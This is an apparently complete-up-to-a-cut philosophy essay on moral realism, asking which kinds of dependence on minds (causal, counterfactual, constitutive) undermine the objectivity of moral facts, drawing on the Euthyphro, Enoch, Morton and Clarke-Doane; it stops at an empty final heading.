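# Mind-dependence and moral realism: which kinds of dependence on minds undermine objectivity

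## Moral realism and the puzzle about dependence on minds

Moral realism is a position in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. In its simplest form, it is the view that moral claims state facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks or feels. This addition is hard to state without saying something false, because so much of what matters morally goes on in minds. Torture is wrong at least in part because it hurts, and a lie differs from an honest mistake in the speaker's intention. If pain and intention help to make acts wrong, then moral facts do depend on minds in some way, and realists who deny mind-dependence have to say which kind they mean.

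### Realism with and without independence

A normative fact is a fact about what is good, right or required, or about what there is reason to do or believe. For example, it is a normative fact that dark clouds are a reason to expect rain. If it is a fact that Nigel ought to keep his promise, that fact is both normative and moral. The claim about Nigel comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which compares it with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Realists hold that both claims purport to report facts, and that each is true if it gets the fact right.

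Basic realism is the view that moral claims state facts and that some of them are true, which is how *Realism, Moral* (Sayre-McCord 2013) defines realism. This definition excludes non-cognitivists, who think that moral claims express attitudes rather than report anything, and error theorists, who think that moral claims are meant to report facts but never do. It includes someone who thinks that cruelty is wrong because her society condemns it. On her view, "cruelty is wrong" states a fact about what her society condemns, and the claim is true.

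Many philosophers find that result too generous and add a condition of objectivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* introduces the idea with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. If everyone thought it was not carbon, everyone would be mistaken, but if everyone thought it was worth more, it would be worth more. On this first gloss, an objective fact is one that holds whatever anyone thinks about it. The gloss is rough, because a thing can owe its existence to minds and still be objective in the sense that realists care about. No car would exist if nobody had designed it, yet a parked car does not vanish when people stop thinking about it.

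Robust realism is basic realism plus the claim that some moral facts are independent of minds in the sense that objectivity requires. A basic realist could hold that slavery is permissible wherever everybody approves of it, but a robust realist could not, at least if she takes the wrongness of slavery to be an objective fact. The distinction goes back to Gideon Rosen's work of 1994, though the labels vary somewhat. Ingram's *Robustness in Moral Reality* (2016) uses "Robust Realism" for a much stronger view, on which moral properties are also irreducible, non-natural (outside the subject matter of the sciences) and authoritative over everyone. A person can accept that moral facts are independent of minds without accepting these further claims.

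Philosophers have not settled on one definition of moral realism. Sayre-McCord, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on moral realism (revised July 2026), treats the two basic claims as the common ground and independence as an extra that some accounts add. *Normative principles and the nature of mind-dependence* (Morton 2021) collects several formulations that make independence central. Russ Shafer-Landau denies that moral truths depend on what any human being thinks of them, Sarah McGrath denies that they depend on what people accept, and David Enoch denies that they depend on attitudes in general. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* likewise treats it as part of objectivity that some moral facts can be fully explained without appeal to stances, which are attitudes for or against something.

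Only some of this is a choice of words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism, self-described realists disagree about theories that base moral truth on the standpoint of an ideal observer or a fully rational agent. Derek Parfit, Enoch and Shafer-Landau think such theories are about something other than moral truth. Other realists think some of these theories may be the best defence of realism. People's moral opinions don't settle the matter either. Sayre-McCord's *The Many Moral Realisms* (1986) points out that realists and anti-realists mostly endorse the same moral claims, and that anti-realists work hard to show that they can. Both sides condemn cruelty, for example, but they disagree about the status of that condemnation.

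### Realism and objectivity can come apart

The definitions so far treat objectivity as part of robust realism. Dunaway's *Realism and Objectivity* separates the two. It uses "realism" for a metaphysical notion, about what exists and how fundamental it is, and "objectivity" for an epistemic one, about how hard a subject is to know about. Roughly, his test counts a subject as objective when someone can form a belief about it competently, without any defect of reasoning, and still not have knowledge. Humor fails this test, because a person who competently finds a joke funny thereby knows that it is funny.

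Dunaway imagines that ethics depends on minds in a very simple way, so that if you want ice cream, I ought to give you some. Suppose I know this rule, and you falsely tell me that you want ice cream. I reason impeccably to the conclusion that I ought to give you some, but the conclusion is false, so I do not know it. This piece of ethics is therefore objective by the epistemic test, although it depends entirely on what someone wants. It is also non-realist if realism is defined, as it usually is, as independence from minds. A subject matter can therefore be objective in one respectable sense and still fail the usual test for realism.

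The example works well partly because the want belongs to someone else, who can mislead me about it. If what I ought to do depended on my own present approval, I would have far fewer ways of going wrong, though perhaps still some, since people do misread themselves. Still, the two senses are distinct, so two people can disagree about whether morality is "objective" while agreeing about everything else. The dispute about mind-dependence mostly uses the metaphysical sense, which the diamond illustrates, and whether moral facts are hard to know is a further question.

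The independence test also gives odd results when the facts in question are mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral realism warns that the test might make realism about psychology impossible, since psychological facts obviously involve minds. Dunaway gets the opposite result from nearly the same test. He argues that nothing depends on itself, so the mental cannot depend on the mental, and every theory of the mind counts as realist. That includes behaviourism, which reduces pain to dispositions to scream and grimace, and which he considers plainly non-realist. The encyclopedia's *Realism* entry avoids this problem by excluding trivial dependencies and "mundane" ones, such as a table's dependence on the people who built it. That is sensible, but it means some dependence on minds is compatible with realism, and it leaves open how to recognise the kind that isn't.

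### Three claims that cannot all be true

The kind of dependence at issue is what philosophers call grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds in virtue of the first. This relation is not causal, since a shirt is coloured in virtue of being red, but its redness does not cause it to be coloured. A ground is full if it suffices for the fact and partial if it is only part of what suffices. The fact that one twin is asleep and the fact that the other is asleep together fully ground the fact that both are asleep, while each alone only partially grounds it.

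Utilitarianism, in the version that matters here, is the view that an act is right if, only if, and because it maximises happiness. Happiness is a state of mind. Consider, then, three claims:

1. Moral realism requires that moral facts not depend on mental facts.
2. Utilitarians hold that the rightness of an act depends wholly on happiness.
3. A utilitarian can be a moral realist.

These three claims cannot all be true: moral realism rules out moral facts depending on mental facts, utilitarians hold that moral facts do depend on mental facts, and some utilitarians are moral realists. If the first two are true, no utilitarian is a realist.

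Morton presents the conflict as a problem for what he calls the Straightforward View, that normative facts are mind-dependent if and only if they depend on mental facts. He first tries to repair the view with two restrictions. The first limits it to non-causal dependence, so that artefacts do not count as mind-dependent merely because someone's intentions led to their production. The second limits it to asymmetric dependence. A theory might hold that wrongness depends on what a certain agent desires, and that her desires depend in turn on prior facts about which desires are good. Because this theory explains the mental facts by further normative facts, it would be odd to group it with theories that trace morality back to somebody's attitudes. The repaired view therefore counts a normative fact as mind-dependent only if it depends non-causally on mental facts that do not themselves depend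 on normative facts.

Both repairs are reasonable, but neither helps the utilitarian. On her view, an act's rightness consists in or rests on happiness, rather than being caused by it. And on her understanding of happiness, whether people are happy does not depend on any moral fact. The same is true of theories on which rightness depends on well-being, if well-being is purely psychological, and of theories on which it depends on the agent's intentions.

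At least one of these claims must be given up. Claim 2 is hard to drop, since it comes close to stating the view itself. A utilitarian could avoid the puzzle by including something non-mental, such as physical health, in the well-being she wants to promote, but the puzzle would remain for utilitarians who count only happiness. Claim 3 is easier to deny, but denying it has a strange consequence. A utilitarian may well believe that maximising happiness would be right even if every human being rejected the idea, and we would have to tell her that she thinks morality is a matter of opinion. Morton asks for more than claim 3. On Morton's view, utilitarianism should leave open whether morality is a matter of opinion, because another utilitarian might believe that the principle of utility is true only because people accept it. The puzzle doesn't need this stronger demand, and a critic could resist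 it while still granting that the first utilitarian is a realist.

That leaves claim 1. Giving it up and settling for basic realism would resolve the conflict but erase the distinction between the utilitarian and the person who thinks that her society's condemnation makes cruelty wrong. Many people wanted the word "objective" to mark that distinction. Keeping the claim unchanged is no better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on anti-realism observes, the moral status of an act nearly always depends in some manner on intentions, pleasures or pains, so an unqualified ban on dependence threatens to make anti-realism trivially true.

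The remaining option is to qualify the claim. Robust realism should rule out only undermining dependence, that is, dependence on minds that would stop a normative fact from being objective. This definition doesn't yet tell us which kinds of dependence are undermining. The qualification might concern the relation of dependence, the kind of mental state, or the person whose state it is. Morton instead focuses on what the moral principles themselves depend on. He argues that any proposal must allow for explanations that almost everyone gives, whatever their metaethics, such as that an act of infidelity was wrong because it hurt someone deeply, or that a person ought to believe something because the evidence favours it.

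### Plato's question

The oldest form of the problem is in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro is prosecuting his father over the death of a servant, and he is confident that this is pious. When Socrates asks him what piety is, he answers that it is what is dear to the gods. But the gods quarrel, and what pleases Zeus may displease Cronos, so the two men agree instead that the pious is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

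His argument has two premises, both of which Euthyphro grants. The first is that the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious. The second is that an act is god-loved because the gods love it, just as a burden is in the state of being carried because somebody carries it. If being pious and being god-loved were the same thing, we could substitute either word for the other. The second premise would then imply that an act is pious because the gods love it, which reverses the first premise. The first would imply that the gods love an act because it is god-loved, which reverses the second. So being pious and being god-loved are different, even if the gods love every pious act.

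Someone who thinks that divine love makes acts pious will not grant the argument's first premise, and then Socrates has no contradiction to show him (though one might still ask what the gods love those acts for, if not their piety). The question has outlasted the argument, and one can ask it about any attitude and any value. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) gives a modern version about kicking dogs. A realist says that we disapprove of kicking dogs because it is wrong, and that our disapproval does not make it wrong. But she can also say that it is wrong because it hurts the dog. Pain is as mental as disapproval, so she accepts a dependence on one mental state and rejects a dependence on another. An account of undermining dependence has to explain why she is entitled to do both.

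### Seven cases

The seven cases below include one about dogs and one about gods. A criterion for which kinds of mind-dependence undermine objectivity should either match our first impressions of the cases or give a good reason for overruling those impressions.

| Case | Claim | Whose mental state | First impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | Kicking a dog is wrong because it hurts. | The dog's | Harmless |
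| Intention | A false statement is wrong because the speaker means it to deceive. | The speaker's | Harmless |
| Consent | Surgery is permissible because the patient agreed. | The patient's | Harmless |
| Custom | An act is wrong because the agent's culture disapproves of it. | Other people's | Harmful |
| Divine love | An act is pious because the gods love it. | The gods' | Harmful |
| Ronnie | Ronnie has a reason to go to a party because he likes dancing. | Ronnie's own | Disputed |
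| Ideal observer | A thing is good because a fully informed, impartial observer would approve of it. | Possibly no actual person's | Disputed |

Pain and Intention look harmless because the mental state seems to be one of the circumstances that bear on an act's moral status, much like the sharpness of a knife. Consent also looks harmless, but it is a harder case. The patient's agreement is an attitude towards the surgery itself, and it makes the surgery permissible. This is roughly similar to Custom, where a culture's disapproval of an act makes it wrong. Hardly anyone thinks that medical consent threatens the objectivity of ethics, so a criterion is too broad if it counts every dependence on approval or disapproval as a threat.

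Divine love is the paradigm that the whole discussion inherited from Plato, and Custom is Morton's example of wrongness that is certainly mind-dependent. Yet Custom can be read in a way that doesn't threaten objectivity. If hosts object to shoes in their house, it may be wrong to walk in with shoes on, partly because they object. Their disapproval seems to matter there because of something else, such as the respect that guests owe to hosts. Custom looks like a threat to objectivity when it is read as saying that disapproval makes the act wrong and nothing further explains why.

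The Ronnie example comes from Mark Schroeder's work on reasons. A robust realist can agree that a man who hates dancing lacks the reason Ronnie has. The dispute starts because Schroeder generalises. On his view, an agent's desires explain all of that agent's reasons, including, presumably, any reason to be kind. Morton places this view among the standard examples of theories that make normative facts depend on minds. So one person may treat Ronnie's case as a harmless fact about enjoyment, while another treats it as the first instance of Schroeder's general theory.

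The disagreement over the ideal observer theory is the same one that already divides self-described realists. On this theory, no actual person's opinion determines what is good, and all of humanity could be mistaken about it at once, as the diamond example seemed to require. But the observer's approval still makes the thing good, so Plato's question still applies. Does the observer approve of the thing because it is good, or is it good because the observer would approve? A defender of the theory has to give the second answer, and must then explain why an approval that may never occur is a more secure basis for goodness than the gods' love.

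## What objectivity is supposed to secure

We can't say whether an ideal observer's approval is a more secure basis for goodness than the gods' love without knowing what we want the basis to secure. The definition of undermining dependence is also of little use until we know what a fact loses when it stops being objective. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, suggests first asking why it matters to us whether morality is objective, then looking for the sense of "objective" that explains why it matters.

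Much of the concern with objectivity is about three things. If a fact is objective, everyone could be mistaken about it. It is also stable, so it doesn't change merely because people come to feel differently about it. And if it is a fact about what people must do, it has authority over those who don't share the attitudes of whoever cites it. A fact can have one of these features and lack another. If the gods' love made acts pious and could never change, piety would be stable, yet the gods could not be wrong about it. Chess players might be wrong for centuries about the best reply to an opening, although the rules of chess have no authority over anyone who doesn't want to play.

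### Room for error

Enoch asks whether a moral claim would still be true if everyone thought otherwise, the same test that distinguished the diamond's carbon from its price. He thinks that gender-based discrimination would still be wrong in a society where everyone approved of it, just as smoking would still cause cancer if everyone thought it harmless. Its members would be missing something important, so someone living there would have reason to fight for reform.

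Suppose that an act is wrong because, and only because, society disapproves of it. If a reformer says that discrimination is wrong while her society approves of it, her claim is false, and it will become true only if society comes to disapprove. Her neighbours can still be mistaken about what most people think, but that isn't the mistake she is accusing them of. If wrongness depends on a group's attitudes in this way, the group seems unable to be wrong about the act itself.

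The best reply is to tie morality to better attitudes, as the ideal observer theory does. That theory allows all of humanity to be mistaken at once, so the reformer can say that her neighbours would agree with her if they understood what discrimination did to its victims. The ideal observer still cannot be mistaken, but that alone proves little, since a perfectly informed astronomer could not be mistaken about the moon's orbit either, and the orbit does not depend on her opinion. The requirement that there be room for error therefore counts heavily against Custom, at least on its threatening reading, and hardly at all against the ideal observer theory. It also raises no problem for pain, since kicking dogs would hurt them just as much if all of humanity believed they felt nothing.

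Enoch draws only a limited conclusion from such comparisons. Many religious people think the doctrines of their faith would be true even if everyone stopped believing them, but it doesn't follow that the doctrines are true. Likewise, our judgments about the approving society show at most that we aim at objectivity when we make moral claims, not that there are objective moral facts.

### Stability when attitudes change

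Enoch borrows a joke from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard about a child who hates spinach and says he is glad he does, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child holds his dislike fixed while imagining that he doesn't have it. It isn't funny when someone says he is glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery, and slavery is wrong. We hold the wrongness of slavery fixed while imagining ourselves approving of it, just as we hold the earth's orbit fixed while imagining ourselves living in the Middle Ages and denying that it moves.

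If slavery were wrong only because people disapproved of it, we could get rid of the wrong either by freeing the slaves or by persuading everyone, slaves included, to approve of slavery. Attitude-dependence seems to make the second option a solution, even though it looks like a way of making things worse.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, offer a reply that also works here, on behalf of expressivists, who are non-cognitivists, and of relativists who think that moral claims concern the speaker's own standards. Take someone whose standard is to maximise total happiness. Her attitude explains why she treats the standard as a constraint on her decisions, but the standard itself isn't conditional on her attitude. When she imagines a future in which she has stopped caring about happiness, she applies the standard she has now and reaches the same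 verdict. The child's case is different because his reason for avoiding spinach includes his dislike of it.

This secures stability, but only from the speaker's standpoint. A slaveholder with different standards can reason the same way and conclude that slavery is permissible even in a world that condemns it. An expressivist will answer that the slaveholder is mistaken, since slavery is wrong, and she is entitled to say so. But she says it by applying her own standards, and her critics wanted to know what makes those standards the right ones.

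The demand for stability is complicated by the fact that harmless dependence on minds can also be unstable. If a patient withdraws her consent on Tuesday, the surgery that was permissible on Monday is no longer permissible, but this doesn't make medical ethics less objective. The requirement that surgeons obtain consent stays the same. A relativist can similarly say that the rule "do what your culture approves of" stays the same while cultures change their minds. So stability alone does not separate Consent from Custom, and we would still need to know what the unchanging rule depends on.

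### Authority over people who don't care

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* contrasts the moral reason to be loyal to friends, which seems to have a genuine claim on our attention, with the reasons to castle early in chess and to do as the Romans do in Rome. If the requirement not to torture animals came from our disapproval, someone who didn't share that disapproval might treat the requirement like a rule in a game he isn't playing.

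One reply is that a rule's source is separate from its scope. My disapproval of cruelty can extend to anyone's cruelty, including that of people who enjoy it, much as a law binds those who voted against it. The critic will say that the law binds them because something other than the vote gives the legislature its authority, and will ask what gives my disapproval authority over people who don't share it. Some defenders of attitude-dependence accept the limit and say that the coherent eccentrics Sharon Street imagines have no reason to give up their strange values.

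In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch's argument from impartiality turns this rather vague worry into a question about conduct. When two people must act together and disagree, may one of them insist? Enoch contrasts three kinds of conflict. In a conflict of preferences, two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather see a film and the other play tennis. They should flip a coin or take turns. In a factual conflict, two people must defuse a bomb, and one correctly thinks that they should cut the red wire, while the other wants to cut the blue one, which would set it off. The one who is right may insist, and perhaps must. In a moral conflict, two people must decide how to test a new drug. The cheaper method causes animals serious pain, which one of them thinks is wrong and the other thinks is fine. Enoch judges that the objector may insist, as in the bomb case,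 rather than flip a coin.

Mancuso (2017), in *Enoch's "Taking-Morality-Seriously Thought" Unpacked and at Work in the Argument from Impartiality*, sets the argument out as a reductio, which assumes a view in order to refute it. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Suppose that moral judgments report simple preferences, on a par with preferring tennis to a film.
2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
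3. In a conflict of mere preferences, the parties should step back from what they want and settle the matter impartially. It is wrong for either to stand her ground.
4. So in moral conflicts it is wrong for either party to stand her ground.
5. But in some moral conflicts, standing one's ground is permissible, or even required.
6. So moral judgments do not report simple preferences.

Enoch calls premise 3 Impartiality. Premises 3 and 5 are both moral claims, so the argument is unusual in using ordinary moral judgment to refute a theory about what moral judgments are. Premise 5 only has to hold in some cases. Enoch concedes that people should often compromise over facts too, for instance when neither side is better justified, and that Impartiality has exceptions even in conflicts of preference.

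The supposition in line 1 is a caricature, as Enoch acknowledges by calling it "Caricaturized Subjectivism". Defenders of more careful theories can reject line 2 by saying that moral attitudes are special and shouldn't be treated like a taste for tennis. Enoch replies that an objectivist can explain why we treat moral conflicts differently, because there is a truth at stake, whereas his opponents have to declare some preferences special without saying why. Mancuso observes that the argument is by then an explanatory challenge rather than a refutation. It also doesn't apply to some views, including those that base morality on responses that all agents necessarily share and those that appeal to rational responses. Enoch calls these views objectivist in at least one sense, so even he doesn't treat every dependence on responses as undermining objectivity.

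### What a subjectivist can say about standing firm

Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* (2014), doubt that preferences and facts differ in the way Enoch's argument needs. If you have two watches and I want them both, you don't owe me one. If I would like more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us is under any pressure to become indifferent. Enoch could restrict Impartiality to cases where people have to coordinate, but then the need to coordinate might be what calls for compromise. Moral conflicts often call for compromise in the same way. Suppose two people can save a child only by agreeing on a method, and each thinks the other's method slightly worse morally. If they have argued and got nowhere, surely they should flip a coin.

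Manne and Sobel propose a rival principle, which they call IMPORTANT. Roughly, it allows me to stand my ground when it is particularly important that I get my way, whatever kind of disagreement we are having. They test it on pairs of cases that match in importance. Jack wants to add shrimp to his and Jill's vegetarian meals. Jill may refuse if she thinks eating shrimp is wrong, but she may equally refuse if she agrees that it's permissible and just finds shrimp disgusting, because a veto over what one eats matters more than getting to eat everything one likes. In another pair, two friends disagree about whether to volunteer for a film society or for an organisation that teaches tennis to troubled youths. Their disagreement is moral, yet neither should insist on getting their way. And if my companion wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog, I should refuse even if he agrees that it is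 wrong and wants to do it for that reason. We then differ only in our preferences, but a great deal is at stake.

If that is right, a theory on which moral facts depend on attitudes can accept the same norms about compromise as Enoch does, without treating moral preferences as special. Manne and Sobel do not extend this to the caricature, which may have no notion of importance beyond what is important *to* someone. In a review of *Taking Morality Seriously*, Sepielli reports Devlin Russell's bolder suggestion that a simple subjectivist wants to be conciliatory about restaurants and stubborn about dogs, and that, on his own theory, this explains why he should be. Anyone who finds the explanation weak has probably already rejected simple subjectivism.

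Sepielli proposes that the dog is a party to the conflict. Impartiality then favours the person who speaks for the dog, since the dog's interest in not being tortured far outweighs anyone's interest in torturing it. Enoch would object that a would-be torturer's judgment gives no reason to torture the dog, not even an outweighed one. Sepielli answers that impartiality requires us to count everyone, but not every preference.

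In a later reply, which Mancuso quotes, Enoch says that the asymmetry still needs explaining even if it "survives only in a small class of cases". That is fair, but a small class supports a weaker conclusion than a large one, and Mancuso worries that filtering the examples so heavily may favour the explanation Enoch already has in mind. I think most readers will agree that Manne and Sobel have the stronger case on whether the argument defeats serious attitude-based theories.

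Someone who cares nothing for dogs will deny that the dog's suffering is important, and an attitude-based theory must still explain why he is wrong.

The drug-testing case also shows that this kind of authority requires little independence from minds. As with the kicked dog, the wrongness may depend on the animals' pain, so long as it doesn't depend on what the objector or her colleague happens to prefer.

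### Whether independence is enough for authority

Even if dependence on attitudes takes authority away, it doesn't follow that independence supplies it. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that independence does not, at least if authority means settling what to do.

Clarke-Doane's target is Timothy Williamson's book *Good as Usual* (2025), which argues that we often express mind-independent truths in normative language and know many of them. Williamson defends this view without any special metaphysics for morality. *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021) assumes that every predicate, however complicated, corresponds to a property, so "wrong" does too. Clarke-Doane agrees that this kind of realism is true, but says that little is needed to make it true.

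The dispute starts from Street's scenario, in which two communities use "good" for different properties and no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use is better. Williamson replies that both communities could still be stating mind-independent truths. Their attitudes would explain which property each community means by "good", but not which things have that property. Clarke-Doane grants this but asks what the communities should do. Suppose that we *ought* to kill one person to save five, but that the other community's word picks out a different property, which he calls *ought-twin*, and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Neither community has a false belief, but someone who knew both sets of facts would still have to decide whether to kill the one. Adding that we ought to be guided by what we ought to do doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to be guided by what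 we ought-twin to do.

Clarke-Doane considers four replies:

- **Knowledge need not motivate.** A realist can say that people sometimes know what they ought to do and feel no inclination to do it. Clarke-Doane answers that his problem concerns deliberation. The person in his example isn't unmotivated; she is still trying to decide.
- **One property is more natural.** Perhaps "ought" marks a deeper division in reality than "ought-twin" does. If naturalness is not itself normative, it seems irrelevant to action. Clarke-Doane cites Matti Eklund's example of two communities with different words for "tasty": if one word happened to track a chemical element, that community would not thereby have better taste. If naturalness is normative, there will be a naturalness-twin as well, and the problem returns.
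- **There are no twin properties.** Williamson would have to give up his generous theory of properties to say this. Even then, Clarke-Doane argues, we could ask whether to consult the normative properties at all.
- **There is no gap.** On this reply, knowing what one ought to do just *is* settling what to do. Clarke-Doane asks whether "settling" names a factual relation. If it does, there is also a settling-twin relation. If it doesn't, then a commitment or intention closes the question, and no fact does.

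The last reply is the most promising for a realist, who may say that "what should I do?" has no meaning beyond "what ought I to do?". She can also object that if no fact could ever settle what to do, it is hardly a defect of moral facts that they don't. Clarke-Doane partly concedes this, since he says that his argument applies to any cognitivist theory, meaning any theory on which moral judgments are beliefs about facts, even if those facts depend on minds. Someone who knows that her culture disapproves of killing the one can still wonder whether to do it. On his view, the only exceptions are non-cognitivists who treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do, which ends in an intention.

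The argument therefore doesn't support mind-dependence, but it does show that "authority" covers two demands. One is that a requirement apply to people whatever their attitudes, so that others may rightly hold them to it. The other is that knowing about the requirement end deliberation. Independence from attitudes plausibly helps meet the first demand but, if Clarke-Doane is right, not the second. A criterion for which kinds of mind-dependence undermine objectivity shouldn't require something that no theory of moral facts can provide, so the relevant demand is the first.

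Any proposed criterion will count some kinds of dependence on minds as harmless. For each kind that it lets through, we can ask:

1. **Error:** Could everyone be mistaken about the normative fact, and not merely about what their own attitudes are?
2. **Stability:** Would the underlying requirement survive if people stopped endorsing it?
3. **Authority:** Does the requirement apply to someone who doesn't share the attitude, and may others hold him to it?

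## Causal, counterfactual and constitutive dependence

The simplest criterion for whether mind-dependence undermines objectivity would be based only on the relation of dependence. A car depends causally on minds because engineers designed it. Whether a surgeon may operate depends counterfactually on the patient's mind because the answer would change if she changed her mind. A banknote's value depends constitutively on minds because the note is worth something in virtue of people accepting it. The Plough depends individuatively on minds because stargazers grouped those seven stars together rather than some others. If wrongness depended on pain in one of these ways and on a culture's disapproval in another, we could use the relation alone to tell which dependence undermines objectivity.

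### Why causes are harmless

Suppose a mining company digs a pit. The pit exists because the directors wanted it, and it would be smaller if they had wanted a smaller one. But it is now forty metres deep whatever they want, and they could all be wrong about its depth. Their decision helped cause the pit to be forty metres deep, but it is not part of what being forty metres deep consists in.

Suppose also that the poisoning is an injustice to the villagers. The directors' greed caused it, so this moral fact depends causally on minds. Still, everyone involved, including the villagers, could fail to see that it is unjust. A change of heart among the directors would not make it just, though it might lead them to pay for a clean well. And the villagers can demand compensation even if the directors feel no guilt. The fact is therefore as stable and authoritative as a realist could want, and it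 leaves as much room for error. The same is true of any moral fact that minds affect only causally, because a mental cause such as greed, like a physical cause such as an earthquake, brings about circumstances without settling whether they are unjust.

Thompson (2025), in *Grounding objectivity*, reports a similar view from the metaphysician Theodore Sider, who insists that there can be objective facts about human beings and their causal influence. On his view, a description isn't objective when the theorist's own point of view intrudes into it, and this need not happen when the description is of what people have caused.

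Something can depend on minds both causally and in a way that threatens its objectivity. People print banknotes and also agree to accept them, but only the agreement threatens objectivity. Some people also confuse the causes of moral facts with the causes of moral beliefs, and conclude that morality is subjective because our upbringing gave us our moral opinions. Upbringing may give us a reason to doubt that we know what is right, but it doesn't make morality subjective, just as learning from parents or teachers that the earth is round doesn't make its shape subjective.

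### Facts that vary with minds

Laurier (2007), in *Essential Dependence and Realism*, gives the standard definition of counterfactual dependence. One fact depends counterfactually on another if it would not obtain without the other and would obtain with it. When both facts obtain, only the first condition matters. Laurier contrasts this with modal dependence, on which it is *necessary* that the one fact obtains only if the other does. Modal dependence is stricter because it covers every possible situation, not just those most like our own. In Consent, the surgery would have been impermissible if the patient had refused, so its permissibility depends counterfactually on her agreement. It does not depend modally on her agreement, because the surgeon might have been permitted to operate without it if she had arrived unconscious after a crash.

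Asking whether discrimination would still be wrong if everyone approved of it tests for counterfactual dependence. The test is useful, but it isn't a reliable way to find out what makes an act wrong. The depth of the pit varies with the directors' wishes but doesn't consist in them. Similarly, suppose that kicking a dog would have been permissible if it had been the only way to get the dog out of the path of a lorry. Then the kick is wrong only if no lorry is coming, but nobody would say that the absence of a lorry makes it wrong.

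In *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, Zangwill thinks this is the normal situation. On his view, many things could have defeated an act's wrongness, and each must be absent for the act to be wrong, but the wrongness doesn't depend on these absences. He concludes that the things that make an act wrong, even taken together, may not guarantee that it is wrong. This departs from the usual definition of a full ground as something that suffices for what it grounds, though a defender of that definition could count the absences as part of the ground.

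The test can also miss a real ground. Suppose the kick hurts the dog and breaks its ribs. If the dog had been under anaesthetic, the kick would still have been wrong because it broke the ribs. So the wrongness doesn't depend counterfactually on the pain, even though the pain is one of the things that make the kick wrong.

A more careful test would not be enough, because people can disagree about grounding while agreeing about what varies with what. Ruth and Thomas, for example, both believe that God exists necessarily and necessarily approves of all and only good things. In answer to Socrates' question, Ruth says that things are good because God approves of them, while Thomas says that God approves of them because they are good. They agree about what is good in every possible situation, so asking what would still be good in other circumstances will not reveal their disagreement.

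Thomas's view, which Zangwill attributes to many moral philosophers, shows that goodness can go together with the states of a mind without holding in virtue of them. Zangwill borrows another example from Kit Fine. Necessarily, Socrates exists if and only if the set whose only member is Socrates exists, but the set depends on Socrates, not the other way round. Similarly, a thing is good if and only if it belongs to the set of good things, but belonging to that set doesn't make it good.

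Conversely, on Ruth's view, goodness holds in virtue of God's mind yet never varies, because that mind could not have been different. Some philosophers get the same result without a necessary God. They define value by the responses that people *actually* have, which keeps value fixed even when we imagine people responding differently.

Whether moral facts vary with people's minds is therefore a poor test of whether they are objective. What a surgeon may do varies with what the patient wants, and this doesn't threaten objectivity. On Ruth's view goodness never varies, but anyone who thinks that Divine love threatens objectivity will think it does so on this view too.

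### What a fact consists in

A banknote's value depends constitutively on people's readiness to accept it. A printing press caused the note to exist, but the note's value consists in that readiness. If everyone permanently lost it tonight, the note would become worthless even though nothing had happened to the paper. The note has its value in virtue of facts about people's minds, and constitutive dependence in this sense is the same relation as grounding.

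Laurier discusses Jenkins's 2005 proposal that realists should deny only *essential* dependence on minds. In Jenkins's sense, one fact depends essentially on another when the second is part of what it is for the first to obtain. Jenkins cites George Berkeley, who thought that truths about the physical world consist in truths about ideas in God's mind. On this proposal, a realist can accept many weaker kinds of dependence on minds.

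Laurier thinks that this makes realism too easy. Realists usually want to deny that a fact depends on our attitudes towards that very fact, and it is hard to see how such an attitude could be part of what the fact is. Adapted to ethics, his argument is roughly this. Suppose that part of what it is for cruelty to be wrong is that we judge it to be wrong. Then whenever we think about the wrongness of cruelty, we are thinking partly about our own judgment. But that judgment is itself about the wrongness of cruelty, so it is also partly about a judgment, and so on, and we never reach anything that was judged in the first place. Someone who thinks that judgments make cruelty wrong probably never meant to say this, so a realist who denies only this has denied almost nothing.

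The argument doesn't apply to every attitude. Disapproval, for example, might be a feeling that people can have without already judging that anything is wrong, which would avoid the circle. Laurier also leaves room for those who take the relevant attitudes to be judgments. He suggests that Sherlock Holmes smokes a pipe because somebody said so, even though a thought about Holmes's pipe is not a thought about what anybody said. Likewise, a relativist can hold that cruelty is wrong in virtue of our attitudes without holding that "wrong" means anything about those attitudes. Laurier admits that the analogy is imperfect, because many philosophers deny that it is strictly true that Holmes smokes.

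In a harder case, from mathematics, Jenkins imagines someone who thinks that what it is for 2 + 2 to equal 4 is for us to construct certain mathematical structures, but also that 2 + 2 = 4 even in possible worlds where nobody exists. Laurier objects that these claims cannot both be true if "what it is" is meant strictly, since nobody constructs anything in such a world. Perhaps the person means that our construction constitutes the truth in some looser sense, even in worlds where we don't exist. Laurier allows that there may be such a relation but doesn't define it, so Ruth's God, who exists in every possible world, seems a safer example for the point about unvarying grounds.

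Constitutive dependence is a more plausible threat to objectivity than causal dependence. One shopkeeper can be wrong about whether banknotes have any value, but it is hard to see how everyone could be. Still, some facts that hold in virtue of minds are objective. Thompson's example is the thought that children have minds. It could not be true without minds, but it is true regardless of what the person thinking it is like or whether she believes it. Thompson concludes that neither a causal nor a constitutive role for minds is enough to defeat objectivity.

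### Dividing the world into kinds

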